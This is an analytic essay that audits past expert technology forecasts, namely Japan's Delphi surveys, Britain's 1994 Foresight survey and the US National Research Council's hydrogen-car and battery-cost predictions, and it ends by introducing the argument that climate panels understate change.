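Roughly every five years since 1971, the Japanese government has used the Delphi method, which RAND pioneered, to ask thousands of scientists and engineers when particular technologies will arrive. Britain ran a similar large survey in 1994. These surveys give auditors far more to work with than a report such as *STAR 21*, because each contains hundreds of forecasts with a year attached, and Japan repeated some questions for decades.

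### How the Japanese surveys work

Committees in each field still decide what to ask by drawing up a list of *topics*. Each topic describes in one sentence something people might achieve within about thirty years, such as the practical use of treatments that stop cancer from spreading. Respondents rate the importance of each topic and say when they expect it to happen. After two rounds, the organisers publish the median year and the range that holds the middle half of the answers.

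In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) reviewed Japan's first five foresight surveys for the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which has run them since the fifth. The first survey had 644 topics and 2,482 responses, and the fifth had 1,149 topics and 2,385 responses. These response counts are about normal for a national exercise. In *A critical evaluation of 42, large‐scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys*, Belton, Cuhls and Wright (2022) give an average of about 2,000 participants.

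From the fifth survey onward, the Japanese teams also had expert panels grade topics from earlier surveys as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. The panels did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when something came about. The table shows the grades given roughly twenty years after each survey, as reported in the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*.

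| Survey | Topics | Year graded | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

When surveys are weighted by their number of topics, about 71% of the topics had come true at least partly, but only 18% fully. NISTEP usually quotes the first figure.

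The share of fully realised topics fell in every survey, from 28% to 10%, partly because the panels had started asking harder questions. The Institute for Future Engineering points out that later surveys had more topics about the widespread use of a technology, which depends on society as well as on engineers and which graders tend to mark as partly realised. Probably more important, the share of topics with forecast dates in the near future fell from about 24% in the first survey to under 2% in the fifth, according to the Institute's figures. Yokoo found that topics with early dates were more likely to come true, so the fifth survey had far fewer of the easier topics.

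### The trouble with "partly"

More than half of all the grades are "partly realised", so the result depends on what the graders meant by that grade. They used it when some of a topic's contents had come true, and also when a topic had come true from some points of view but not others. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the 1992 survey that arrived more than five years early, and the graders marked all thirteen as only partly realised.

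Some of these grades are reasonable. Respondents had expected tourist trips around the earth by 2016, and by the end of 2009 a few rich people had paid to visit the International Space Station. Others are hard to defend. One topic was that human efforts would help balance the earth's heat budget by 2016. The graders called this partly realised in 2009, when the planet was still gaining heat. They gave the same grade to artificial intelligence that imitates the brain's thought processes, three years before the neural-network breakthrough of 2012.

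The graders had some reason to be generous, because in 2009 they sat on the twelve panels preparing the ninth survey and so were judging a method they were using themselves. Yokoo concludes that the 70% figure shows "the reliability of a certain amount of the results". A safer conclusion is that most of the topics described a direction that technology did take. An official who relied on a topic to predict whether a specific thing would exist in twenty years would have been right less than a fifth of the time.

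The results also varied by field. Health, medicine, the life sciences and the environment had high shares of topics that were at least partly realised, and information technology had a high share that were fully realised. Transport and energy had low shares on both measures. New cars, railways and power stations need large investments and often public consent, while new software needs much less of either.

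### The 2023 evaluation and the reasons for failure

NISTEP published another evaluation in 2023, Kurogi and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*. It uses grading reported in the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022). The grading covered 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the seventh survey, published in 2001, 384 that had appeared only in the sixth, from 1997, and 147 from the fifth that earlier graders had marked as unrealised. About 70% had come true at least partly. Including the 147 topics previously marked as unrealised will have lowered the rate a little.

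The procedure was better than in 2009. Researchers first looked for press releases and news reports as evidence for each verdict. They then asked NISTEP's network of experts about the topics they could not settle, and specialists made the final decisions. But the specialists had worked on the surveys before, so the graders were still not independent.

The researchers sorted the failures into five causes. Yokoo gives examples of each from the earlier surveys.

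| Cause of failure | Topic | Forecast year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | A vaccine against HIV | 2003 |
| Social obstacles | Disposal of solidified high-level nuclear waste | 2009 |
| Cost | Profitable mining of deep-sea minerals | 2006 |
| A rival technology | A worldwide ISDN network, a digital telephone service | 2004 |
| Little demand | Electronic newspapers sent out by broadcast | 2001 |

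In the first five surveys, technical difficulty was the most common cause of failure overall, and it accounted for more than 75% of failures in medicine and health care. Cost mattered more in energy, transport, construction and space. Communications had the most topics that lost out to a rival.

Forecasting a technology that lost to a rival is a different kind of mistake from forecasting one that nobody could make work. The respondents who expected a worldwide ISDN network were right that people would soon send data to almost any country, but they did it over the internet instead. The newspaper topic is another example, whatever the graders thought about demand, since people now read newspapers on screens without a broadcast signal. Solar cells are a more important one. The 1987 and 1992 surveys included a topic on large cells of amorphous silicon, a cheap thin-film material, that would turn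 more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. Respondents expected them in 1998 and then in 2004, and neither forecast came true. Solar power spread anyway, using ordinary crystalline silicon, and many panels now on sale exceed 20%. An auditor has to mark the topic as wrong, but a minister who had read it as a forecast of good, affordable solar panels would have been wrong mainly about the date.

None of the early Japanese surveys mentioned the internet by name, but all of them included services that people now use it for. Respondents in 1971 expected a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels by 1980, and those in 1992 expected people to search libraries of books and films electronically by 2005. The Army's experts of 1992 had described the components of the web, but the Japanese panels came closer to describing what ordinary people would do with them.

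### 70% realised and 25% accurate

In 2026, Niyazov and colleagues found that forecasts on the 167 transport topics in the Japanese surveys (647 observations) were accurate only about 25% of the time. This does not contradict NISTEP's figure of 70%, because NISTEP's graders asked whether something had happened by the time they looked, while an accuracy score for a dated forecast also depends on whether it happened at about the right time.

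Suppose a survey has 100 topics, all forecast for fifteen years ahead, and an auditor checks them after thirty years.

| What happened | Topics | Realised at least partly? | Accurate date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came true close to year 15 | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Came true much earlier or later | 25 | Yes | No |
| Came true only in part | 20 | Yes | No |
| Did not happen | 30 | No | No |

The survey scores 70% on one measure and 25% on the other, and both are correct.

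The realisation rate also favours forecasters more than date accuracy does, because it can only rise. A topic that comes true forty years late still counts as realised, even though its forecast date was wrong. Yokoo reports that the share of fully realised topics does increase over time, but about 30% of topics never seem to progress. Transport was one of the weakest areas in the Japanese audits, so accuracy across all topics might be higher than 25%. The transport figure is not a reliable guide to accuracy in medicine or electronics.

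### Dates that kept moving

Because the panels often repeated a topic, Yokoo could follow how its forecast date changed. Her two clearest examples are preventing the spread of cancer and a citywide system for controlling road traffic. Where two panels asked about the same topic, the table gives both dates.

| Survey | Cancer: forecast year | Years ahead | Traffic: forecast year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
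| 1971 | – | – | 1983 | 12 |
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 | 1996 | 19 |
| 1982 | 1999 and 2003 | 17 and 21 | 1997 | 15 |
| 1987 | 2002 and 2005 | 15 and 18 | 1998 | 11 |
| 1992 | 2007 and 2011 | 15 and 19 | 2003 | 11 |

Between 1977 and 1992, the forecast date for cancer moved fourteen to eighteen years later, so by their own estimate the experts were no nearer to the goal than when they started. In the ninth survey, of 2010, respondents expected researchers to develop a drug by 2023 and doctors to be using it generally by 2032. In 2018 American regulators approved a drug, apalutamide, because it delayed the spread of some prostate cancers. A lenient grader could now call the topic partly realised, although no treatment works for most cancers.

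Asking the same question repeatedly lets readers see whether the forecast date keeps moving, which they cannot learn from a single survey or a committee that reports only once. A reader of three consecutive surveys could have noticed the date moving and discounted the forecast in the fourth.

But the experts were too pessimistic about some topics. Yokoo found that 20 to 30% of the topics with forecast dates later than the audit had already come true, at least partly. In the life sciences, 46 topics from 1992 had forecast dates after 2010, and graders marked 29 of them as realised or partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two such topics came early. Yokoo suspects that people assume anything in biology "must require a long period of time". The figures include topics graded "partly realised", a generous grade, so the true number of early arrivals is probably smaller.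 But lenient grading alone cannot explain such a large gap between biology and energy.

### What a second round changes

The second questionnaire is supposed to improve the answers. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba (2016) measured its effect on the 2014 survey, which had 932 topics. Of the 4,309 people who answered in September, 1,933 answered again in October. For each topic, respondents predicted when the technology would work and when society would be using it.

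Between the first and second rounds, the median date moved later on about a fifth of the topics, typically by two or three years, and the range narrowed on about half. The range narrowed most for the dates of social use, where the middle half of the answers often covered ten years or more in the first round and most often covered about five in the second. Respondents changed little else, and almost never revised their views on how important or uncertain a topic was.

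Most individuals did not revise their dates either. About 85% of the answers on when a technology would work stayed the same, as did 82% of those on when society would use it. Among the people who did change their answers, roughly seven in ten moved toward the most common one. Those who had given very early dates tended to choose later ones, and those who had given very late dates usually chose earlier ones. A group can therefore look much more certain after a modest number of people with extreme dates move toward the middle, even though most members have kept their original answers.

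A second cause of the shift toward later dates was a change in who responded. More than half the respondents dropped out after the first round. On average, 16% of the dropouts on each topic rated their own expertise as high, compared with 12% of those who stayed. In September, those who stayed had already given later dates than the dropouts on many topics. Yokoo and Koshiba therefore made a separate comparison using only the people who answered twice.

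| Date when the technology works | Median later | Median earlier | Range narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in each round | 22% of topics | 6% | 41% |
| Only people who answered twice | 16% | 8% | 38% |

Topics whose forecast dates moved later outnumbered those whose dates moved earlier by 16 percentage points among all respondents, but by only 8 points among those who answered both rounds. About half of the apparent caution therefore came from a change in who answered rather than from respondents changing their minds. The dropouts had little effect on the narrowing. Earlier Japanese surveys kept more than 80% of their respondents for the second round, so dropouts should have distorted those results much less.

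### Did later mean more accurate?

Yokoo and Koshiba compared the two rounds of answers with each other, not with what happened, so their results cannot show whether the second round made the forecasts more accurate. If experts are usually too hopeful, later dates should be better on average, but moving a date by three years changes the score in only a few cases. Suppose the median forecast for a topic in 2014 was 2024 and moved to 2027 in the second round. With a success window of 30% of the horizon, the first forecast would be correct if the event came in 2021–2027, and the second if it came in 2024–2030. The later forecast would do better if the event came in 2029 and worse if it came in 2022. Both would be wrong if it came in 2045, as with the cancer treatments whose forecast dates kept moving later.

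The transport study provides a direct test. Niyazov and colleagues found that 26.4% of the first-round forecasts were accurate and 23.4% of the second-round ones. The overall rate of about 25% is midway between these, so the 647 observations were probably divided about equally between the rounds. With 323 in each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.264 × 0.736 / 323 + 0.234 × 0.766 / 323) ≈ 0.034

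or 3.4 percentage points. The observed difference, 3.0 points, is smaller than that. Chance alone would produce one at least as large about 38% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a second round that is 10 points worse to one that is 4 points better. Even with 647 observations in each round, the difference would not be significant (p ≈ 0.21).

This simple test has two faults, which work in opposite directions. First, it treats the rounds as separate samples, although they cover the same topics. A paired test would look only at forecasts whose verdict changed between rounds, and it could detect a smaller effect. A three-point difference is about ten forecasts out of 323, which would be significant in a paired test if no more than about 24 verdicts had changed. Second, the study has nearly four observations for every topic, and these are not independent, so the real sample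 is smaller than it looks. The fairest reading is that the second round made little difference to accuracy, although improving accuracy is the main reason for asking people twice.

In the 2014 survey, the shift to later dates was strongest for the nearest forecasts. Of the 245 topics that respondents first expected to work technically by 2020, the median forecast moved later on 106 and earlier on only nine. Of those first expected in 2025, about as many moved earlier as later. Now that 2020 has passed, an auditor could check the original and revised medians for that year against events in eight fields to see which were more accurate.

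The narrower range may do more harm than the later median. If the second round halves the range without making the median more accurate, the actual date will fall outside the range more often. NISTEP partly accepted this point in its tenth survey, where it based the main analysis on first-round answers to keep the full spread of opinion.

### The minority and the missing topics

Yokoo and Koshiba give an example of what a median can hide. A few months before physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986, some respondents to a Japanese survey hinted that such materials might come soon, but the published result did not reflect their answers. This is a weakness of the method, though the example is less serious than it sounds. When about 2,000 people comment on about a thousand topics, somebody will be right about almost anything, and nobody reading the comments in early 1986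 could have told these hints from all the others that led nowhere.

Cloning is a better case because the whole group was wrong. In 1971 respondents expected scientists to be able to clone laboratory animals from body cells by 2000. In the sixth survey, they put the cloning of livestock from body cells at 2015. Just after they had answered, in February 1997, Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. The signed error is −3 years for the 1971 forecast and −18 for the later one. The topics are not identical, but the experts had clearly not come closer to the right date after twenty-six more years of biology. By then they probably knew more about the obstacles, which a single experiment got around.

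A survey also can't forecast developments that its panels leave off the list of topics. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched about 10,000 topics from the Japanese surveys for the terms "AI" and "artificial intelligence".

| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

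The panels asked about AI only while it was fashionable. The only AI topic in 2005 was a chip that could understand feelings, and respondents gave it an importance score of 49, down from 64 in 1997. In 2010, two years before the breakthrough in image recognition, no topic on the list used either search term. This search could miss topics on speech recognition or robots that described AI without naming it. Still, the panels had dropped the subject by name just when a long-range survey would have been most useful, and the thousands of anonymous respondents had no way to add it back. A Delphi survey shares this weakness with an ordinary committee, because a small group meets beforehand to set the agenda.

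By 2019 AI was again a major subject in the surveys. One topic that year described AI spreading so far that 30% of people of working age would not work, and a topic in 2025 concerns measures to prepare for AI that surpasses humans. The 44 topics on AI in 2025 show that the panels have noticed it, but they are no more evidence of foresight than the Air Force's attention to the internet was at the end of 1995.

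### Britain's survey of 1994

The British government set up its Technology Foresight programme in the early 1990s to help decide where to direct research. According to *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997), from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), the government's chief scientific adviser chaired a steering group, and fifteen panels covering whole sectors of the economy considered social, economic, environmental and market trends over the next ten to twenty years. To consult more widely, the programme ran a Delphi survey that asked experts when each of about 1,200 statements, roughly eighty per panel, would come true.

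The British exercise combined a survey with panels, which wrote the recommendations. The Royal Society praised the openness of the survey but complained that very tight timetables had pressured the panels to reach conclusions "before data had been fully analysed". It also thought the division into fifteen panels looked arbitrary.

In 2009 Felix Brandes audited the statements from three of the survey's fifteen panels: chemicals, energy, and retail and distribution. Only a small minority of the statements had come true, although the experts' own dates for most of them had passed. This result is better compared with the Japanese figures for full realisation, 10 to 28% after twenty years, than with the much higher Japanese figure of 70%. The 70% includes a middle grade that covered more than half of the topics, and it was measured after two decades, while Brandes checked after little more than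 one.

Brandes's result is good evidence of short-range optimism, the tendency to expect too much of the next few years. But the audit came too early to test the long-range forecasts properly. An audit in the 2000s could find that a development forecast for 2015 had already happened, but not that it was late. The British evidence therefore cannot show that experts were less optimistic about the distant future. It also comes from only three panels. Energy was a weak field in Japan too, and a sample that included information technology might have produced better results.

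### Experts who promote their own fields

Brandes suggested that some of the optimism was strategic. The survey fed into decisions about research priorities, so an engineer who said his technology was thirty years away would have given ministers a reason to fund a different one. Anonymity protects a respondent from his colleagues' disapproval, but he still gains if money flows to his field. The colleagues answering the same question gain too, and if they all give overly optimistic forecasts, the median will also be too optimistic.

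A low realisation rate can't show whether the experts were lobbying or sincerely mistaken. People who spend their lives on a technology usually believe in it, and they may know a lot about the laboratory and very little about regulators, customers or rival products. Comparing insiders with outsiders on the same topics would help. The economist Gunther Tichy did this with an Austrian survey in 2004 and found that respondents who rated themselves as most expert were also the most optimistic, people in business more so than academics. That fits self-interest, since firms have products to sell, but it also fits honest enthusiasm.

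The 2014 Japanese survey provides weak evidence of the same pattern. People who dropped out after the first round rated themselves slightly more expert than those who stayed, and had given earlier dates on many topics. However, the difference in dates was statistically significant on only about one topic in ten.

In *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) studied the respondents to Japan's fifth survey and argued that groups made up only of experts would give more reliable results. They wrote five years after the survey, and fewer than 2% of its topics had near-term dates, so they can hardly have compared many forecasts with events. Their advice may still be right for questions about whether a technology is physically possible. For questions about when people will be using it, the specialists' dates should be later, at least in fields such as energy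 and transport.

Most of the long-range life science topics in the Japanese surveys seem to have arrived earlier than forecast, even if the grading was generous. If experts routinely gave early dates to attract public money, these topics should have arrived late, because life scientists depend on that money as much as anyone. Self-interest may well shorten some forecasts, but it does not determine the direction of the error in every field.

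## The National Research Council on hydrogen cars and batteries

Between 2004 and 2010 the National Research Council (NRC) published three reports on how American drivers might use less oil. Two dealt mainly with hydrogen cars, in which a fuel cell turns hydrogen into electricity, and the third with plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery charged from the grid and burn gasoline once the battery is low. The hydrogen reports described millions of cars that never appeared. In the plug-in report, the NRC predicted that batteries would stay expensive for decades, but they became cheap within ten years.

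The same committee, apart from one member who resigned in between, wrote the 2008 hydrogen report and the 2010 plug-in report, so a change of experts does not explain the contrast. The membership lists are in *Transitions to Alternative Transportation Technologies* (Ramage, 2008) and *Plug-in Hybrid Electric Vehicles* (Ramage, 2010), which the committee's chairman presented to a federal advisory panel.

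### Ceilings and forecasts

In *The Hydrogen Economy* (2004), an earlier National Research Council committee imagined hydrogen cars entering the American market in 2015 and reaching a quarter of sales around 2027. It assumed that engineers had already made the cars as cheap, safe and reliable as gasoline ones. The committee called this an optimistic vision and "not a prediction".

Congress then asked for the "maximum practicable number" of hydrogen cars that could be on the road by 2020. In 2008 the National Research Council committee answered 2 million, rising to 60 million by 2035. It thought this possible if engineers met their cost targets, buyers liked the cars and the government subsidised them heavily. The committee stressed that this was "not a forecast of what is likely or probable". *Automotive Fleet*, a trade magazine, left the conditions out of its headline, *Two Million Hydrogen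 Vehicles Could Be on Roads by 2020* (2008).

The committee gave both a ceiling and a forecast for plug-in hybrids. The table compares its 2020 figures for plug-in hybrids and hydrogen cars with approximate American sales.

| Report | Figure for 2020 | Type of figure | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Hydrogen cars are 6% of new sales | Ceiling | Under 0.01% |
| 2008 | 2 million hydrogen cars on the road | Ceiling | 9,000 sold in all |
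| 2010 | 4 million plug-in hybrids on the road | Ceiling | 0.6 million sold in all |
| 2010 | 1.8 million plug-in hybrids on the road | Forecast | 0.6 million sold in all |

An auditor can grade only the last row as a prediction. The hydrogen figures are ceilings, so poor sales cannot prove them wrong. But a ceiling more than 200 times the actual number is of little use to an official, especially when the committee gives no probability that its conditions will hold.

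The forecast date of market entry was accurate. Hyundai began leasing a fuel-cell car in California in 2014, and Toyota began selling one there in 2015. But sales were far below those in the 2004 scenario, which put hydrogen cars at 10% of sales in 2024, or about 1.6 million cars. Americans bought roughly 600 that year, and fewer than 20,000 in all by the end of 2025.

The forecast for plug-in hybrids was three times too high. It almost exactly matches the total for plug-in hybrids and all-electric cars combined, because Americans had also bought more than a million all-electric cars by the end of 2020. The match is a coincidence, since the National Research Council left all-electric cars out of the 2010 study. Its forecast of 13 million plug-in hybrids by 2030 now looks much too high. By the end of 2025, Americans had bought nearly 8 million cars of both types, but only about 2 million were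 plug-in hybrids. Worldwide, people bought about 20 million plug-in hybrids and all-electric cars in 2025. These made up roughly a quarter of all new cars, and more than half of new cars in China.

Other forecasters were more optimistic about plug-in hybrids and less accurate. The University of Michigan projected about 3.5 million of them by 2020, according to ACEEE, an energy-efficiency group. In the lowest of three scenarios from PNNL, a national laboratory, plug-in hybrids reached 9.7% of the market by 2023. Their actual share of sales that year was about 2%.

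### How fast battery prices fell

Engineers quote battery costs per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of either *nameplate* capacity, which is everything the cells can hold, or *usable* capacity, which is the part the car draws on. Cars leave some capacity unused to make the battery last. The National Research Council's *Transitions to Alternative Transportation Technologies* (2010) put usable capacity at half of nameplate capacity in early models. It put the cost of a battery pack for a car with a 40-mile electric range at $14,000, or $875 per nameplate kWh and $1,750 per usable kWh.

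The committee's most probable nameplate cost was $560 in 2020 and $500 in 2030. The implied annual change up to 2020 is

(560 / 875)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ −4.4%

The research firm BloombergNEF surveys what buyers pay for complete packs. Its averages were about $1,190 in 2010 and $137 in 2020, both in 2020 dollars, and $108 in 2025, in 2025 dollars. The committee's battery tables do not specify which year's dollars they use, so the table below treats the committee's figures as 2010 dollars and uses American consumer prices to convert the actual prices to match.

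| Cost per nameplate kWh, 2010 dollars | 2010 | 2020 | Later | Annual change to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, conservative | $1,000 | $638 | $575 (2030) | −4.4% |
| Committee, probable | $875 | $560 | $500 (2030) | −4.4% |
| Committee, optimistic | $625 | $400 | $360 (2030) | −4.4% |
| Actual average | about $1,000 | about $115 | about $73 (2025) | −19% |

The committee's forecast implied that battery prices would fall 2.8% a year from 2010 to 2030, but they fell about 16% a year from 2010 to 2025. Its probable figure for 2020 was nearly five times too high, or four times too high if the committee meant 2020 dollars. The average price fell to $500 in about 2014, a signed error of −16 years. By 2015 it was below even the committee's optimistic figure for 2030.

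The actual average includes the large packs in all-electric cars and buses, which cost less per kilowatt-hour than small hybrid packs. But even if hybrid packs cost twice the average, their 2020 price would have been about $230 per kilowatt-hour, well under half the forecast.

All three of the committee's estimates fall by 36% in the first decade. The range of $400 to $638 therefore covers disagreement about what batteries cost in 2010 but not the main unknown, which was how fast they would get cheaper. A reader could easily have thought the range was generous.

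The error also changed the policy conclusions. The committee defined the break-even year as the one in which the whole fleet's fuel savings would match the extra cost of that year's new cars. Under its optimistic battery costs, hybrids with a 40-mile range would break even in 2040, after about $400 billion in subsidies. In an appendix to the report, the National Research Council's *Scenarios*, the committee also tested the Energy Department's goal of $300 per usable kWh by 2020, which moved the break-even year to 2024 and cut the subsidies to about $25 billion. Actual prices fell below that goal, so the committee's model would have given a much more accurate answer with a more accurate battery price.

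### Why the battery estimate was too high

The committee's main argument was about learning. Many products get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

price = starting price × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

Cumulative production doubles quickly for a new product and slowly for a mature one. Manufacturers were already making billions of lithium-ion cells for phones and laptops, so the National Research Council committee thought that most of the easy savings had already been made. It wrote in another appendix, *Estimation of Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs*, that more factories were "unlikely to have a great impact on costs". The data it cited seemed to support this view, showing that lithium-ion costs had fallen by about 35% between 2000 and 2008, but by only about 5% after 2004.

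The error came partly from counting batteries rather than the energy they store. One 40-mile pack stores as much energy as about 3,500 phone batteries of the time. The committee's cost table assumed a million plug-in hybrids a year by 2020. If all of them had the 40-mile pack, they would have needed 16 million kWh of batteries a year, well over half of what the world produced in 2010. With that much new demand ahead, the battery industry was not near the end of its growth.

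The forecast also depends on which batteries the forecaster counts. During the 2010s, the total of all lithium-ion batteries ever made grew roughly tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. At a learning rate of 18%, a common estimate for vehicle packs, that growth would have cut $875 to about $450. The total for vehicles alone started close to zero and grew perhaps 500-fold, or nine doublings, which gives about $150. The second answer is much closer, though it is easier to choose the right count in hindsight.

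Much of the growth came from places the committee barely considered in its cost estimate. It assumed 25,000 plug-in hybrids a year in 2015, but people worldwide bought about half a million plug-in cars that year. China had become the largest market because of subsidies and local restrictions on registering gasoline cars. Its manufacturers also brought down the cost of iron phosphate cells, which contain no nickel or cobalt. The committee had listed this chemistry and rated its safety as good, but had not expected it to make batteries so cheap.

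Two assumptions about the car added to the error. The committee thought the casing, cooling and electronics made up half the cost of a pack and would get cheaper no faster than the cells. By 2020 they made up only about a quarter, partly because larger packs spread the cost of the electronics over more cells. The committee also expected carmakers to use only half of a battery's nameplate capacity for the first five years or so. The Chevrolet Volt, the hybrid it had used as the model for its 40-mile car, used about 65% from its launch in late 2010.

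The committee's caveat about breakthroughs is a weak defence of its forecast. It said prices were unlikely to fall by more than 50% in twenty years without a major breakthrough, such as batteries that react lithium with air. Prices fell by almost 90% in ten years with improved versions of the lithium-ion cells it had studied.

The experts also depended heavily on industry for data. They reviewed published estimates, heard presentations, then checked their figures with companies and made some adjustments. Battery makers know their present costs better than anyone, but they have commercial reasons to slightly distort what they tell outsiders, and they could not know how much China would spend. The committee reported good agreement among its advisers about the rate of improvement, but this was weaker evidence than it seemed because the advisers were drawing on much the same experience.

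### The objections in 2010

Supporters of electric cars attacked the report immediately. The Electrification Coalition, a group of executives that included the head of Nissan, said the Volt's pack cost $500 to $625 per kWh, not $875, according to Inside Climate News' *2010 Will Not Be the Year of the Electric Car, Consultants Say*. The coalition complained that the committee had ignored economies of scale, and said a 40-mile hybrid would pay for itself by 2015 without a subsidy. An expert at the Electric Power Research Institute agreed that the committee had overstated future costs, Green Car Reports wrote.

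Other critics objected to the committee itself. *Plug-In Community Needs to Respond to Outdated/Biased NAS Report*, a post on EVWind, pointed out that the NRC had formed the committee to study hydrogen and then asked it to judge a rival technology. The chairman, who had retired from ExxonMobil, acknowledged that reconvening a committee for a different purpose was unusual. The membership list includes retired executives from Ford and ChevronTexaco but nobody from a battery company.

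After releasing an early version of the report, the committee responded to criticism of its cost estimates by adding the appendix on battery packs, but it did not change the estimates. It explained that many people were confusing nameplate with usable capacity, and it listed published estimates of current costs from $500 to $1,500. For the Volt, it took the $7,000 cell cost reported in the press and doubled it to cover the rest of the pack. On economies of scale, it repeated that the factories were already large and efficient.

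The critics were right about future prices, but their case on current prices was weaker. BloombergNEF's average for 2010 is higher than the committee's $875, although the Volt's pack may have been cheaper than average. The coalition's claim about 2015 did not come true. General Motors was still relying on a federal tax credit of $7,500 to sell the Volt that year, and it stopped making the car in 2019.

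The most accurate forecast quoted at the time came from Pike Research, a consulting firm, which expected prices to halve from $940 in 2010 to $470 in 2015. That is a fall of 13% a year, three times as fast as the committee forecast. The actual price in 2015 was lower still, at about $320 in 2010 dollars.

### Why the hydrogen cars did not arrive

Fuel cells would become cheap only if factories made hundreds of thousands a year, but few people would buy hydrogen cars until they were cheap and there were places to refuel them. Plug-in cars largely avoided this problem, partly because their owners could charge them at home. In a 2008 presentation, Ramage envisaged 180,000 hydrogen filling stations and 80,000 miles of pipeline by 2050, at a cost of about $400 billion. In 2025 the United States had only about fifty public stations for hydrogen cars, nearly all in California, where Shell had closed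 its stations the year before.

The fuel was also far too expensive. The 2008 committee thought small plants at filling stations could supply hydrogen for $3 a kilogram in 2015 if the transition went ahead. Californian drivers were paying around $36 a kilogram by 2024, with few customers to share the cost of the equipment.

The scenario also depended on about $55 billion of federal money by 2023, including research funding. Within a year of the report, Energy Secretary Steven Chu proposed sharp cuts to the hydrogen programme, as Grist reported. Congress restored some of the money, but large subsidies for hydrogen cars never followed. Meanwhile, the government committed $2.4 billion of its 2009 stimulus to batteries and electric vehicles.

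The National Research Council's 2004 hydrogen committee wrote that all-electric cars might become the preferred alternative if batteries improved dramatically. In 2008 a successor committee chose not to evaluate electric cars because their costs and appeal to buyers were too uncertain. It compared hydrogen cars only with gradually improving gasoline cars, and so left out their strongest competitor.

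### Later estimates

The 2010 committee recommended revisiting its battery costs within several years, and the National Research Council did so in *Transitions to Alternative Vehicles and Fuels* (2013). A new committee expected packs for all-electric cars to cost roughly $200 to $250 per kWh by 2030, about half the earlier figure. This was still too high. The average price fell below $250 in about 2016, well before 2030. In 2021 another National Academies committee, which could draw on a decade of falling prices, expected $90 to $115 by 2025. The actual average for all-electric cars that year was $99, or somewhat less in 2021 dollars.

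The committees were therefore willing to change their numbers. But the National Academies do not appear to have published an explanation of why the 2010 estimates were wrong, and they have a rule against revising finished reports, so the old figures remain in print uncorrected.

### Did the committee favour the status quo?

The battery forecast is a good example of the bias that critics suspect. The committee extrapolated a few years of slow progress over the next twenty and dismissed the Energy Department's goals as "extremely aggressive". Forecasts of solar power have often underestimated progress too.

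The hydrogen report does not fit this pattern, because the same people described a complete change of fuel, with 60% of the fleet running on hydrogen by 2050. The report was optimistic partly because Congress had asked for a maximum, and the committee's firmer statements were more cautious. For example, it said that hydrogen cars were unlikely to compete on cost until several years after 2020, which has proved correct.

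But the committee also treated the two technologies differently in ways that Congress had not required. In the hydrogen model, the cost of a car fell as production grew, but in the plug-in model, costs followed the same path over time regardless of how fast the cars sold, because the committee expected economies of scale to save little. In the committee's 2010 comparison, hydrogen cars broke even in 2023 in the ceiling scenario and a mixture of plug-in hybrids with the same growth in sales broke even in 2032, so an official who relied on it would have backed the wrong technology.

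The two reports are enough to reject the claim that committees always lean toward the status quo, but not to show which way they lean on average. The committee may have been harder on batteries because it knew more about them. Lithium-ion cells had a long commercial record, including several recent years of disappointing progress, while no one had yet mass-produced a fuel-cell car and found out what would go wrong.

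## Climate panels and the charge of excessive caution

Climate science has the most developed argument that experts who must reach agreement will understate change. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama". They thought scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one, and so predict too little change more often than too much. Most of their cases come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body whose volunteer authors review the published research every five to eight years. Scientists write the long chapters, and governments then approve a short summary line by line.

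The charge against climate panels goes further than the usual complaint that committees are timid, because it specifies the direction of the error. If it is right, officials should expect the real outcome to be worse than a panel's central estimate.

### Restraint, false alarms and agreement

Brysse and colleagues trace the bias mainly to scientists' values. Scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion, so they are more suspicious of frightening results. The same habit appeared in the 1980s, when geologists argued over whether a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. No industry had a stake in the answer, but the palaeontologist Dale Russell thought his colleagues would favour whichever explanation satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment".

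False alarms also harm scientists more than missed ones do. In January 1992 NASA researchers found high levels of an ozone-destroying chlorine compound over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole could open that spring. The late winter was warm, no hole formed, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman promised to issue no more press releases without "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable attack on scientists for being too calm. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". His claim can't be checked because nobody had recorded those private guesses.

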